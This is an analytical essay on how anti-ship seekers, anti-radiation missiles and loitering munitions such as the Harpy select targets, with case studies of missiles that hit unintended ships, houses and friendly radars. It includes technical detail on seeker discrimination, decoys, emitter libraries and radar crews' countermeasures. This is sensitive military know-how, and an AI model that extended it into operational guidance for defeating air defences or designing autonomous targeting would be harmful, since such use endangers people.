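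Seekers can also test what an object looks like. One simple test is length, which a radar can estimate from the difference in distance between the nearest and farthest parts of a ship. Koks (2014), in *Statistics of Radial Ship Extent as Seen by a Seeker*, suggests that a seeker might use this measurement to reject small vessels such as fishing boats. The difficulty is that it depends on the angle of approach. If a ship is an ellipse of length L and width W, and the missile approaches at an angle θ from its bow, the measured length is

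√(L² cos² θ + W² sin² θ)

A ship 100 metres long and 20 metres wide measures 100 metres from the bow and 20 from the side. By this formula, it measures less than 50 metres from nearly a third of all directions. A seeker that rejected everything shorter than 50 metres would exclude many fishing boats, but it would also miss this ship from those directions. A lower limit would miss fewer warships but accept more fishing boats.

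More elaborate tests compare the object with stored data. The SLAM-ER, a land-attack missile derived from the Harpoon, received an upgrade in 2002 that lets it select a target by comparing its infrared image with a preloaded reference image. An operator can still take over at any time. Some American search weapons reportedly compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only what is in it. Some newer seekers use a trained neural network for this comparison.

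The latest Exocet has a radar that can detect small differences in speed, which helps it separate real ships from interference. Defense Mirror's *Exocet Anti-Ship Missile Receives New Radar Guidance System* reports that the radar can pick out specific ships within a group. The French Navy was satisfied with a September 2023 test that simulated electronic warfare, according to Janes (2023). One successful test shows that the radar can work in such conditions, but not how often it would pick the wrong ship.

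Designers can also limit how long a missile searches. The early Harpoon destroyed itself if it found no target. A later version flies a cloverleaf pattern and keeps searching until it runs out of fuel. The longer search gives the missile a better chance of finding a ship that has moved, but also more time to find a ship other than its target.

### Decoys, clutter and lookalikes

All of these tests can fail. Ships defend themselves with chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, and with transmitters that imitate a ship's echo. Koks studied ship lengths to help build better false echoes. He wondered whether some measured length was so common that a decoy should imitate it, and concluded that designers probably need not aim for any particular value. Decoys with a wide range of apparent lengths could therefore fool a seeker that relies on length.

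A seeker can fail because of its surroundings, even when the enemy does nothing to deceive it. A Javelin's infrared seeker cannot distinguish a vehicle from a background at the same temperature, a condition the U.S. Army calls crossover. In a city, fires and clutter can also prevent it from locking on. If a weapon locks on before launch, the gunner can often see the problem and hold fire. If it locks on after launch, there may be no one watching when the seeker fails.

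The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) calculated how much information a weapon would need to find a moving target on land or at sea among "false contacts", real objects that the weapon could mistake for the target. The target has to be within the seeker's view, and the seeker has to reach the target before it accepts another object. The density of false contacts usually mattered most.

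In one case, a target moved at 40 knots among false contacts that were on average 3,000 feet apart. A weapon with a simple seeker, which could not tell the target from the false contacts, needed a new position report every 30 seconds, accurate to 500 feet, to find the right object 90 per cent of the time. A launch aircraft with a better sensor, which rejected 80 per cent of false contacts, needed a report only every 75 seconds. Vehicles in a military convoy may be only 150 feet apart, and the committee thought a weapon would then need either much more accurate reports or effective automatic recognition.

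A slight ability to recognise targets hardly helped the simple seeker. It had to reject 60 or 70 per cent of false contacts before the crew could manage with significantly less information. These figures come from a calculation rather than a trial, and they assume that the target manoeuvres to evade its pursuers. Still, they suggest that a modest improvement in a seeker does not justify firing it on much older information.

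The hardest mistake to prevent is an attack on a different object of the same kind. A merchant ship can be as long as a warship and return as strong an echo, and in 1982 Argentine Exocets hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying British supplies. A narrower gate helps only if the other ship is outside it. The article from the U.S. Naval Institute raised the question of whether a crew firing a Tomahawk would know if friendly or neutral ships were close to the target. If the seeker would accept such a ship as a target, the crew has to find out another way whether one is there before firing. In the 90-kilometre example, that information will be at least five minutes old when the missile arrives.

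## How do anti-radiation missiles and the Harpy find radars?

A radar has to transmit to work, and any suitable receiver can detect its pulses. Anti-radiation weapons home on those pulses. They avoid much of the trouble an anti-ship seeker has in separating a hull from the sea, because the sea does not emit radar pulses. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) calls tanks harder targets than radars because tanks do not transmit. But a radar's crew can switch it off, and the weapon then has no signal to follow.

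An anti-radiation weapon can often detect a radar well before the radar can detect the weapon, because the radar's pulse has to travel only one way to reach the weapon but has to return for the radar to detect it. The strength of the pulse at the weapon falls with the square of the distance, while the strength of the echo at the radar falls with the fourth power. Doubling the distance cuts the pulse to a quarter of its strength and the echo to a sixteenth.

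### Finding the direction

The simplest way to find a radar's direction is to compare signal strengths. A seeker can have four antennas, pointing slightly up, down, left and right. If the left one receives the strongest signal, the radar is to the left, and the missile turns until the signals are equal.

A more precise method compares when the wave reaches two antennas. Unless the radar is straight ahead, the wave has to travel slightly further to one of them, so the two signals are out of step:

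phase difference = 2π × spacing × sin(angle) / wavelength

A radar operating at 3 gigahertz has a wavelength of 10 centimetres. If the missile's two antennas are 5 centimetres apart and the radar's signal reaches them a quarter of a cycle apart, the radar is 30 degrees off the missile's nose. Wider spacing gives a finer measurement, but beyond half a wavelength several directions produce the same reading. Designers solve this by combining a widely spaced pair of antennas with a closely spaced pair.

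Small weapons have trouble measuring the direction of radars that use long wavelengths. If a weapon's antennas are 20 centimetres apart and it measures phase with an error of 10 degrees, its error in direction is about 0.8 degrees for a 3 gigahertz radar nearly straight ahead. For an early-warning radar in the same position at 200 megahertz, whose wavelength is 1.5 metres, the error is about 12 degrees.

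A single measurement gives a direction but no distance. A weapon can estimate the distance by taking bearings from two places and finding where they cross, but it can also attack without knowing the distance, because proportional navigation does not need it. Against a target on the ground, the missile's own speed is a fair approximation of the closing speed.

### From pulses to a type of radar

Near a battlefield, the receiver may pick up thousands of pulses a second from many radars. It records each pulse's frequency, length, strength, direction and time of arrival. A processor then groups pulses with similar frequencies and directions and looks for regular gaps between them.

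Suppose a receiver picks up pulses at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds. The sequence looks irregular because it combines pulses from two radars, one transmitting every 1,000 microseconds (at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000) and the other every 700 (at 100, 800, 1,500, 2,200 and 2,900).

The gaps between pulses also indicate what a radar is for. Many radars wait for the most distant echo of interest before they send the next pulse. A radio wave travels 300 kilometres in 1,000 microseconds, enough to reach an aircraft 150 kilometres away and return. A radar that guides missiles over shorter distances can send pulses more often.

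The movement of the beam, called its scan, is another clue. A rotating search radar sweeps past the receiver at regular intervals, so its signal rises and fades every few seconds. A radar tracking the aircraft that carries the receiver stays pointed at it, so its signal stays strong.

The processor compares these measurements with an emitter library, a stored list of the signals that known radars produce. In this invented example, the signal matches the search radar:

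| | Signal received | Library entry: missile-guidance radar | Library entry: search radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (gigahertz) | 2.85 | 2.8 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Gap between pulses (microseconds) | 995 | 300 to 500 | 900 to 1,100 |
| Pulse length (microseconds) | 1.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Scan | Peaks every 5 seconds | Steady while tracking | Peaks every 4 to 12 seconds |

The weapon could not have matched the signal to one entry by frequency alone, because both entries cover 2.85 gigahertz. An airport radar could also produce this signal, since many operate between 2.7 and 2.9 gigahertz and rotate about once every five seconds. Engineers can narrow the ranges to exclude airport radars, but the weapon may then ignore an enemy radar whose crew has changed its settings. Designers of anti-ship seekers face the same trade-off when they set a minimum target length.

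A match identifies a type of radar. Whether that type is treated as hostile depends on what people knew about its owners when they wrote the library. Iraq, for example, bought the Roland air-defence system, which France and Germany also used, so a Roland radar's signal could not show which side was using it.

Libraries also go out of date. Armed forces collect radar signals in peacetime with aircraft, ships and satellites, and their opponents keep some settings in reserve so that nobody can record them before a war. Many modern radars change frequency or timing from pulse to pulse, which makes their signals harder to sort and match.

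None of this requires a learned model. Engineers write the library's entries, and anyone with access to it can check which measurements will trigger an attack. CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) describes the Harpy's technology as not particularly sophisticated and says engineers could have built such a weapon decades earlier.

### When the radar switches off

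The American Shrike missile, which US aircraft carried in Vietnam from the mid-1960s, could steer only while it was receiving a radar signal. Ground crews had to fit a seeker for a particular frequency band before take-off, and their choice partly determined which radars the missile could attack. North Vietnamese radar crews learned to transmit briefly and to switch off when they suspected a launch, which usually caused the Shrike to miss.

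The HARM, which entered service in the 1980s, is designed to work even if the crew switches off the radar. Its speed gives the crew less time to react, and if the signal stops, the missile uses its own motion sensors to continue towards the radar's estimated position.

How well this works depends on when the crew switches off the radar. At 1,200 kilometres per hour, a missile 10 kilometres away is 30 seconds from impact, and an error of one degree in direction would put it 175 metres off target. At 2 kilometres, it is six seconds from impact and the same error would put it only 35 metres off. The crew therefore has a good chance of surviving if it switches off the radar half a minute before impact, but may not survive if it waits until the last few seconds. A later version, the AGM-88E, adds satellite navigation and a small active radar that can search for the target after the signal stops.

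The British ALARM, which the Royal Air Force first used in the 1991 Gulf War, could wait for a radar to come back on, so it could attack one that was silent when the pilot fired. In its loitering mode, it climbed to roughly 12 kilometres, opened a parachute and drifted down while its seeker searched for radar signals. If a radar began to transmit, the missile released the parachute and dived. It could wait only minutes and could not move to another area.

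### Firing at a radar that is not on

A HARM crew can fire in several modes, which leave different amounts of the choice of target to the missile. In self-protect mode, the aircraft's warning receiver detects a radar that threatens the aircraft and passes the details to the missile. In target-of-opportunity mode, the missile's seeker detects radar signals while still attached to the aircraft and shows the crew the radars it recognises, and the crew picks one. In both modes a person has chosen a particular signal, although the crew usually cannot see the radar and relies on the library to identify it.

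In pre-briefed mode, the crew program the missile to search for a particular type of radar and fire it towards a place where they know or suspect there is a radar. The radar may be silent at launch. If one of the right type starts transmitting while the missile is in the air, the missile homes on it. If nothing transmits, the missile is likely to be wasted.

It is hard to say who selects the target in this case. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts an operator who preselects a specific target with one who chooses a category and leaves the weapon to find a member of it. A pre-briefed shot at a battery that reconnaissance aircraft photographed that morning is close to preselecting a specific target. But if the battery has left and another radar of the same type switches on nearby, the missile may attack that radar, which nobody chose, and so for a few minutes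 it does much the same job as a Harpy.

Scharre and Horowitz separate the two weapons by whether a launch without a particular target would be a waste. This mode also weakens that test, because a crew that fires at a suspected site knows the missile may find nothing but fires anyway, since the shot may keep the radar off while friendly aircraft pass. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, US forces sent drones and decoys towards Baghdad to get Iraqi crews to switch on their radars, then fired HARMs at the radars that came on.

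### A Harpy mission from start to finish

The Harpy extends this kind of attack from minutes to hours. Before launch, its crew loads a route, an area in which it may attack and the radar signals it should look for, and can also rank the targets. The crew then launches it from a canister, and a small engine drives it towards the area.

According to SIPRI, the Harpy switches on its anti-radar seeker when it reaches the target area, then circles while searching for radar signals. It is not meant to attack a signal that matches nothing in its library of known radars. If several radars match, it may choose among them using preloaded priorities, and if the preferred type does not appear, it is supposed to move on to a secondary target. The newer Harpy NG can carry several such sets of instructions.

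The Harpy then dives. IAI's 2025 brochure advertises a vertical strike, which the company says makes the warhead more lethal. A steep dive also helps because many search radars have poor coverage directly overhead.

Watts and Bode (2023) report in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that the Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes circling if the radar switches off. A HARM cannot do this because it lacks the fuel and the wings to go round again. The Harpy loses little by abandoning a dive if it has hours of flight left. Breaking off protects the radar's crew only while they keep the radar off. The crew can therefore interrupt the attack, which the people who launched an original Harpy have no way to do.

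Aborting matters because the Harpy is slow. At its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, it needs about 97 seconds to cover five kilometres, although it flies faster in a dive. A HARM covers the same distance in about 15 seconds. A radar that transmits for ten seconds at a time may therefore survive a Harpy that is some distance away. The Harpy can, in principle, use each short transmission to get a little closer.

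Most loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no suitable target, according to SIPRI. Watts and Bode write that a crew can also program the Harpy NG to ditch in a designated area.

### Range, endurance, age and users

Published figures for the Harpy's endurance and range vary widely. Scharre and Horowitz calculated an endurance of 2.7 hours from a range of 500 kilometres, which *Army of None* and Brookings round to two and a half hours. Watts and Bode, citing IAI's website as it stood in early 2023, give nine hours but a range of only 200 kilometres. Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the weapon, also advertises up to nine hours. IAI's current page gives neither figure.

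The Harpy's two ranges, 200 and 500 kilometres, must measure different things. An aircraft that took nine hours to fly 200 kilometres would average 22 kilometres per hour, which is too slow to stay in the air. The shorter range is probably how far from its launcher the Harpy can search, and the longer one the total distance it can fly.

The endurance figures of 2.5 and nine hours probably describe different Harpy models. SIPRI attributes nine hours to the Harpy NG, which IAI first showed in 2016 with a longer range and a seeker that covers more frequencies. IAI may now be selling the newer weapon under the old name. The 2.5-hour figure is the original's range divided by its top speed. It is a reasonable minimum because aircraft usually loiter below top speed.

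The date the Harpy entered service is also uncertain. In a brochure dated October 2025, IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience in the field, which would put the Harpy in service by 1985. SIPRI traces the idea to Israel's success against air defences in Lebanon in 1982, when it used anti-radiation missiles together with decoy drones, and dates the first loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) says that IAI unveiled the Harpy in the early 1990s. The Harpy could have entered service in secret before then, but fielding it within three years of the Lebanon war would have been very fast. IAI may be counting from the start of development.

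The sources agree more about who uses the Harpy. Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and Scharre and Horowitz name the same four foreign buyers. IAI says only that several air forces operate it.

### Four and a half minutes and two and a half hours

The Harpy's longer flight gives a mobile radar much more time to move. The area where the radar might be grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it, as it does for a ship beyond the horizon.

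If a truck-mounted radar that can drive at ten metres per second is seen at the moment of launch, it could travel 2.7 kilometres during a HARM's flight of four and a half minutes, so it might be anywhere in an area of about 23 square kilometres. During a flight of two and a half hours, which is 33 times longer, it could travel 90 kilometres, and the area would be about 25,000 square kilometres, roughly 1,100 times larger.

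For real radars, the difference can be greater or disappear. A mobile radar that takes five minutes to pack up cannot leave before the HARM arrives, but it can go almost anywhere during the Harpy's flight. A radar on a concrete tower does not move, so the rule is irrelevant to its location.

The Harpy's crew sets a fixed boundary for its search, but what lies inside that boundary becomes uncertain over time. A truck moving at ten metres per second can cross an area 20 kilometres wide in 33 minutes. Over two and a half hours, vehicles could enter and leave such an area several times, so a survey made before launch may be a poor guide to which mobile radars are there at the end. The survey remains useful for fixed sites such as airports.

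In *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, Morse (1977) studied searches for something that may have moved since it was last seen, such as a submarine or a lost child. If the searcher arrives an hour after the sighting, searching for more than another hour adds little to the chance of success, because the area the target could be in grows faster than the searcher can cover it. This does not apply to radars that are silent most of the time. If a radar switches on at random, once an hour on average, the chance that it does so at least once is 7 per cent in four and a half minutes and 92 per cent in two and a half hours. Waiting makes the Harpy effective, but it also gives any other radar that fits the library more time to transmit.

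The US Navy disliked this kind of uncertainty at sea. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, told Scharre that crews were not confident they knew how the situation would change while the missile flew. It could not reliably tell a Soviet warship from a merchant ship in the way. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also worried about wasting an expensive missile if there was no target. The Navy retired it in 1994 without ever firing it in combat.

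Radars are better suited to this kind of search because few civilian vehicles send out the pulses of a missile-guidance radar. Land-based search radars are harder to distinguish from civilian ones, since some of them resemble airport radars.

### Why a silent radar is a success

An air-defence crew threatened by an anti-radiation weapon risks being hit if it transmits. If it keeps its radar off, it cannot find aircraft or guide many of its missiles, so enemy aircraft can fly past and the attacker may achieve its aim without destroying anything.

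Armed forces call this suppression, as distinct from destruction, and IAI sells the Harpy for both. On its website, IAI promises "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". In Vietnam, American crews known as Wild Weasels did a similar job by flying towards missile batteries to draw their attention, so that the crews or other aircraft could attack the batteries. According to Brookings, the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in that war. Brookings describes loitering munitions as a way to search for batteries and attack them without risking a pilot.

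Time in the air matters more for suppressing a radar than for hitting it once. If each HARM threatens a radar for four and a half minutes, an air force would need to fire about 33 in succession to cover two and a half hours, and keep aircraft close enough to fire them. One Harpy could cover the same period, provided the radar's crew believed it was there and could not shoot it down.

Crews who believe a Harpy could be overhead may keep their radars off even when none is there, or when the aircraft above them is a cheap decoy. Once the threat ends, they can switch the radars back on, because they are still intact. A well-organised air defence can also reduce the effect by using a distant radar to search the sky while the one nearest the attackers stays off until the last moment.

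The Harpy's record is hard to judge because it can suppress radars without destroying them. A Harpy that crashes after hours without finding a target may have led a missile battery to keep its radar off all that time. Counting destroyed radars would miss this effect, and perhaps only the air-defence crew would know why the battery did not transmit.

### The American versions

The United States tried to build similar weapons in the 1980s. Seek Spinner was a small Boeing drone that the Air Force wanted to launch from the ground. Northrop's Tacit Rainbow was a jet-powered missile that an aircraft would launch towards an area, where it would circle and wait for radars. Neither entered service. Northrop was already flying Tacit Rainbow test missiles in the 1980s, although *Army of None* dates the start of work on the missile to the 1990s.

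Seek Spinner and Tacit Rainbow competed for the same task, and the Air Force dropped Seek Spinner first. Tacit Rainbow had technical problems and rising costs, and the Pentagon ended it in 1991, when the Cold War was over and defence budgets were falling. The Air Force also had the HARM, with the aircraft and trained crews to use it, so it needed a second kind of anti-radar weapon less than Israel did.

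Discomfort with autonomy better explains some other cancellations. According to SIPRI, controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason Germany, Britain and the United States gave up several later loitering weapons, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. SIPRI's examples include the LOCAAS but not Seek Spinner or Tacit Rainbow, so the history of those two weapons is weak evidence that the American military found autonomous attacks on radars unacceptable.

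Israel was left with most of the market. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz thought the Harpy was the only operational loitering munition that chose its own targets. In 2017 SIPRI counted four, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. SIPRI's count was higher partly because it included weapons that can also work under an operator's control.

### Adding a camera

A Harpy can attack only targets that transmit. The Harop, which IAI first showed in 2009, has daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way operator link. It flies by itself to a holding area. The operator then directs it towards a target, picks the target on a video screen and orders the attack, and can also call the attack off. Watts and Bode list Israel, Azerbaijan, India, Morocco and Turkey among the Harop's users.

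Unlike the Harpy, the Harop has a link that lets an operator choose the target and a camera that extends the choice to targets without radars. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in control. SIPRI counted six targets, including artillery, air-defence systems and a bus carrying volunteers. Even with an operator, a Harpy could not have found the bus, because it finds targets only by their radar signals.

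It is unclear whether the Harop can still hunt radars by itself. SIPRI says it has a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacks on air defences. Watts and Bode list cameras as its only sensors, although they also quote analysts who describe it as homing on radar signals. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) calls the Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radar seeker. If that is right, the Harop that IAI sells today does not have both.

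The Mini Harpy, which IAI introduced in 2019, carries both an anti-radar seeker and a camera. The seeker can detect a signal and point the camera at its source, and the operator looks at the picture before approving an attack. The picture can show whether the radar stands next to a school, which the emitter library cannot. If the radar switches off, the vehicle may still be visible on camera.

In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, Boaz Levy, the IAI executive in charge of the programme, said the weapon was meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. It waits in the air and then attacks "within seconds". If the target is about to move or hide, any human check has to fit into that time. IAI offers the Mini Harpy with both a fully autonomous mode and a mode with a person in control, according to its product page. Watts and Bode cite a report that ties the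 first mode to the anti-radar seeker and the second to the camera. The buyer can therefore choose to have it attack radars without a human check.

The Mini Harpy is much smaller than the original Harpy. The 2025 brochure lists a weight of 50 kilograms, a seven-kilogram warhead, a range of 100 kilometres and an endurance of one hour, half the 120 minutes that Janes reported when the weapon was new. A Mini Harpy can therefore suppress a radar for less time than the original, unless the crew launches several in turn.

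### Copies and relatives

China bought Harpys from Israel, and the sale later caused a dispute between Israel and the United States. Scharre and Horowitz mention an allegation that China then reverse-engineered its own version. The Chinese ASN-301, which appeared in public in 2017, looks very much like the Harpy and does the same job. The resemblance makes copying likely, but it is weak evidence of whether China copied the seeker and the library, which matter more than the shape of the wings.

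Taiwan has a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang. Its developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first displayed it in 2017. Outside observers called it a near-copy of the Harpy, but institute officials called the similarities coincidental. Watts and Bode give it an endurance of five hours and a range of 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach radars deep inside mainland China.

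Like the Harpy, the Chien Hsiang reportedly breaks off its attack if the radar switches off. Officials say it can then wait for the signal to return while flying more than 500 kilometres further, which would take about two and a half hours at that speed. It reportedly carries cameras as well as a radar seeker, which would contradict IAI's claim that only the Mini Harpy has both. Taiwan planned to build 104 of them, with delivery scheduled for 2025 or earlier as of November 2022.

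## How often did these weapons hit the wrong thing?

Four incidents between 1972 and 2003 show how self-guiding missiles came to hit things their crews did not mean to hit. They are not enough to calculate an error rate, because too little is known about the other shots.

| | Likely target | What the missile hit | What most likely failed | Would a link to the missile have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
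| USS *Worden*, 1972 (Shrike) | A North Vietnamese radar | An American warship | Not established | Only if the crew noticed the mistake during the flight |
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 (Exocet) | The carrier HMS *Hermes* | A British supply ship | The seeker's choice after it met decoys | Perhaps, but the carrier might then have been hit |
| Sofia, 1999 (HARM) | A Yugoslav radar | A house in Bulgaria | Guidance after the radar went silent | Possibly |
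| Patriot battery, 2003 (HARM) | An Iraqi missile battery | An American radar | Identification before launch | Probably not |

The *Worden* is the weakest case because it is uncertain what the aircrew thought they were firing at when American Shrikes hit the ship off North Vietnam. The missile could have homed on the ship because it had no emitter library with which to reject a friendly radar in the band its seeker covered. With this design, the crew could have mistaken the ship for a battery, or they could have aimed at a real battery while the seeker followed a different signal.

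### The *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, two Argentine naval jets, each carrying one Exocet missile, attacked the British carrier group off the Falkland Islands. The pilots flew in low with their radars off and climbed twice to look for targets. On the second climb, they saw two large ships behind a smaller one and chose the largest, according to *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022). They fired from within 30 miles and turned for home. The missiles flew about ten miles a minute and needed roughly three minutes to arrive.

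Historians disagree about which ship the pilots had chosen. In a secret paper to the prime minister a week later, the Ministry of Defence reported that the small frigate HMS *Ambuscade* had lured the missiles away with chaff and that they had then homed on the *Conveyor*. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, gave much the same account in his memoirs and thought the pilots had probably fired at the frigate. Brooks, who had served on the *Conveyor* as an officer, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, the board of inquiry's report and witnesses. He concluded that the pilots had probably aimed at *Hermes*, which lay beyond *Ambuscade* on the same line. An archive summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* situation report, which *Hermes* sent about an hour after the attack, also names the carrier as the target. The report is evidence only of what the flagship's staff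 believed, not of what the pilots saw, but it is older than the official version.

In Brooks's reconstruction, the missiles' seekers switched on about five miles from *Hermes*'s expected position. They probably locked on to chaff briefly, lost it as the missiles flew through, and searched again. *Hermes* and the *Conveyor* were both ahead, with *Hermes* bow-on and trailing her own chaff and the *Conveyor* almost side-on. Both missiles hit the *Conveyor*. Twelve people died, and the fire destroyed three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters that British troops needed ashore, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Falklands Campaign* (1982).

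The British had agreed that the carriers and the *Conveyor* should turn end-on to approaching Exocets to be less visible to the seekers. This tactic depended on the seeker selecting ships by the strength of their echo. If the seeker instead measured length along its line of sight, the method Koks studied, a ship would have appeared longest when end-on.

The *Conveyor* was supposed to point her stern at the missiles because she carried cluster bombs and aviation fuel near the bow. Instead, *Hermes* ordered her on to a course of 040 degrees, which exposed her side. Brooks suspects that someone garbled an order to turn 40 degrees to port. That turn would have taken the ship from 170 degrees to 130, directly away from missiles approaching from 310, but the explanation is still a guess. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a website that presents Brooks's research, Woodward said he would have countermanded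 the order if he had known about it, and the captain of *Hermes* could not explain it.

A link to the missiles would have helped only someone who could still see the ships. The pilots could have kept watching by staying in radar view, but HMS *Invincible*, the other carrier, had missiles that could reach visible aircraft up to 40 miles away. If the pilots had stayed and had a link, they would presumably have sent the Exocets back towards *Hermes*, which had far more people on board, so correcting the error might have killed more people.

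That evening *Invincible* also fired six Sea Darts, semi-active missiles which do need outside support, and they exploded close to *Hermes*. Brooks thinks the crew had probably fired them at *Hermes*'s chaff.

### The house in Sofia

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, but hurt nobody. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, that the pilot had fired in self-defence, and that the missile strayed after the radar shut down. If this is right, the pilot had identified the target correctly.

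Shea described the sequence of events but did not explain the cause. A HARM that loses its signal should still come down near the radar's estimated position. This one landed in another country. It came down 30 miles from the border according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, and 40 miles according to CBS News.

Analysts who knew the missile told the newspaper that, without a signal to follow, it would have flown to the end of its range. If that happened, it either had no usable estimate of the radar's position or failed to steer by it. Alternatively, the seeker may have picked up a different radar near Sofia. These failures would need different remedies, and NATO was still investigating when Shea spoke. The analysts also speculated, without offering evidence, that the Yugoslavs had deliberately provoked the shot near the border.

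A link might have helped more in this case than in the other three. A pilot whose warning equipment showed that the radar had gone silent could have ordered the missile to destroy itself while it was still over Yugoslavia. But if pilots aborted every such shot, radar crews could defeat the missile by switching off their radars. Designers could also make a missile destroy itself once it has flown well past the radar's estimated position. This requires no link, but the estimate has to be reasonably accurate.

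A day earlier, a laser-guided bomb, which does need outside support, had fallen short and hit the Yugoslav town of Surdulica. Yugoslav officials said at least 16 civilians died.

### The Patriot battery

On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a missile battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM and damaged the radar, which turned out to belong to a US Army Patriot air-defence battery deployed against Iraqi missiles. The battery's crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

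The HARM hit the radar that the pilot had fired at, so the seeker worked and the mistake came before launch. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the aircraft as firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing" (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). He thought the pilot probably knew that a radar was tracking the plane but may not have known whose it was.

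The emitter library may also have been at fault. A Patriot radar's signal should not match the library entry for an Iraqi one, but the board did not explain in its public summary whether the F-16's equipment mislabelled the signal or the pilot fired without waiting for a label. The full report is secret, and the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why such incidents happened.

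Patriots also endangered friendly aircraft. One had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing two people, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 about ten days later, killing the pilot. In one case, the battery had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving the operators more control.

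A link between the pilot and the HARM would have helped only if someone had told the pilot about the mistake while the missile was in the air, which was unlikely. The board found that American air-defence systems shared information poorly and that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". The friend-or-foe system also performed badly, as it had in many exercises. Better communication between the aircraft and the battery might have prevented the launch.

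### Dividing errors by shots

Commonly cited totals are about 2,000 HARMs fired in the 1991 Gulf War and more than 700 in the 1999 Kosovo campaign. The one known hit on Sofia is about 0.14 per cent of the 700, but this counts only an error that a foreign government noticed and complained about. A minister told the British parliament in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria and that NATO had admitted to five, according to Hansard (1999), the parliament's official record. She did not say that all five were HARMs, but if they were, the figure would rise to about 0.7 per cent.

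Neither figure includes missiles that came down in Yugoslavia. In Sofia, Bulgarian officers examined the wreckage and identified the missile. But a HARM that fell in a Serbian field might have left no public record, and one that destroyed a civilian radar during a night of bombing might have been attributed to another weapon. Investigators would need to know where each missile landed and which radar its crew had meant to attack, and in wartime they seldom have both facts.

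Misses are also hard to count because a shot can miss its target and still serve its purpose. If a crew fires to suppress a radar, and the missile hits an empty hillside after the radar goes silent, the air force may record a success. The same shot would have been an accident if someone had been on the hillside.

In 1982, Argentina fired five Exocets from aircraft: two on 4 May, two on 25 May and one on 30 May. One hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*, two hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, and by the British account the other two hit nothing. Argentina also fired Exocets from shore, one of which hit HMS *Glamorgan* in June.

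Even with a reliable total, the error rate depends on what counts as an error:

- If any British ship was an acceptable target, none of the five hit the wrong thing.
- If the pilots wanted *Hermes* on 25 May, two of the five did, or 40 per cent.
- If *Sheffield* was also a mistake because the Argentines were after a carrier, three did, or 60 per cent.

The two missiles that hit the *Conveyor* were not independent trials either, because they flew side by side through the same chaff and had the same two ships in front of them. It would be as reasonable to count one error in three attacks.

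The Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. The Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but nearly one in five of the eleven engagements that the summary describes. The rate per flight is useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, while the rate per engagement helps an officer decide how far to trust the system when it reports a target. For a loitering munition, the equivalent of a flight might be every civilian or friendly radar that transmits while the weapon is overhead, but nobody publishes that number.

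### The Harpy's combat record

The Harpy matters most here, but the evidence about it is the thinnest. Watts and Bode's 2023 catalogue lists its users and functions but no use in combat. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts write that it is unclear whether armed forces have ever fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Press reports on the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan described Indian use of the Harop, and some said that India also sent Harpys against Pakistani radars, but these reports do not establish what any Harpy hit.

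The Harop's record is fuller, but it doesn't measure how often an automatic seeker picks the wrong target, because an operator can choose the Harop's targets. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that Azerbaijan's 2016 Harop strike on a bus of volunteers killed seven. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in the 2020 war to destroy air defences, and an adviser to its government called the weapon very effective. Both men spoke for a side in the conflict, and neither gave the number of launches or misses. If the operator saw the bus and chose it, the strike is evidence about that person's decision rather than about an automatic seeker. It is also unclear how much the Kargu-2 did by itself in its reported attack in Libya.

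The lack of known Harpy accidents is therefore poor evidence that the weapon is safe. Suppose that armed forces had launched 20 Harpys in combat and investigators had confirmed that none hit the wrong radar. An error rate of 14 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05. The actual evidence is weaker still, because the number of launches is unknown and no one has published such an investigation.

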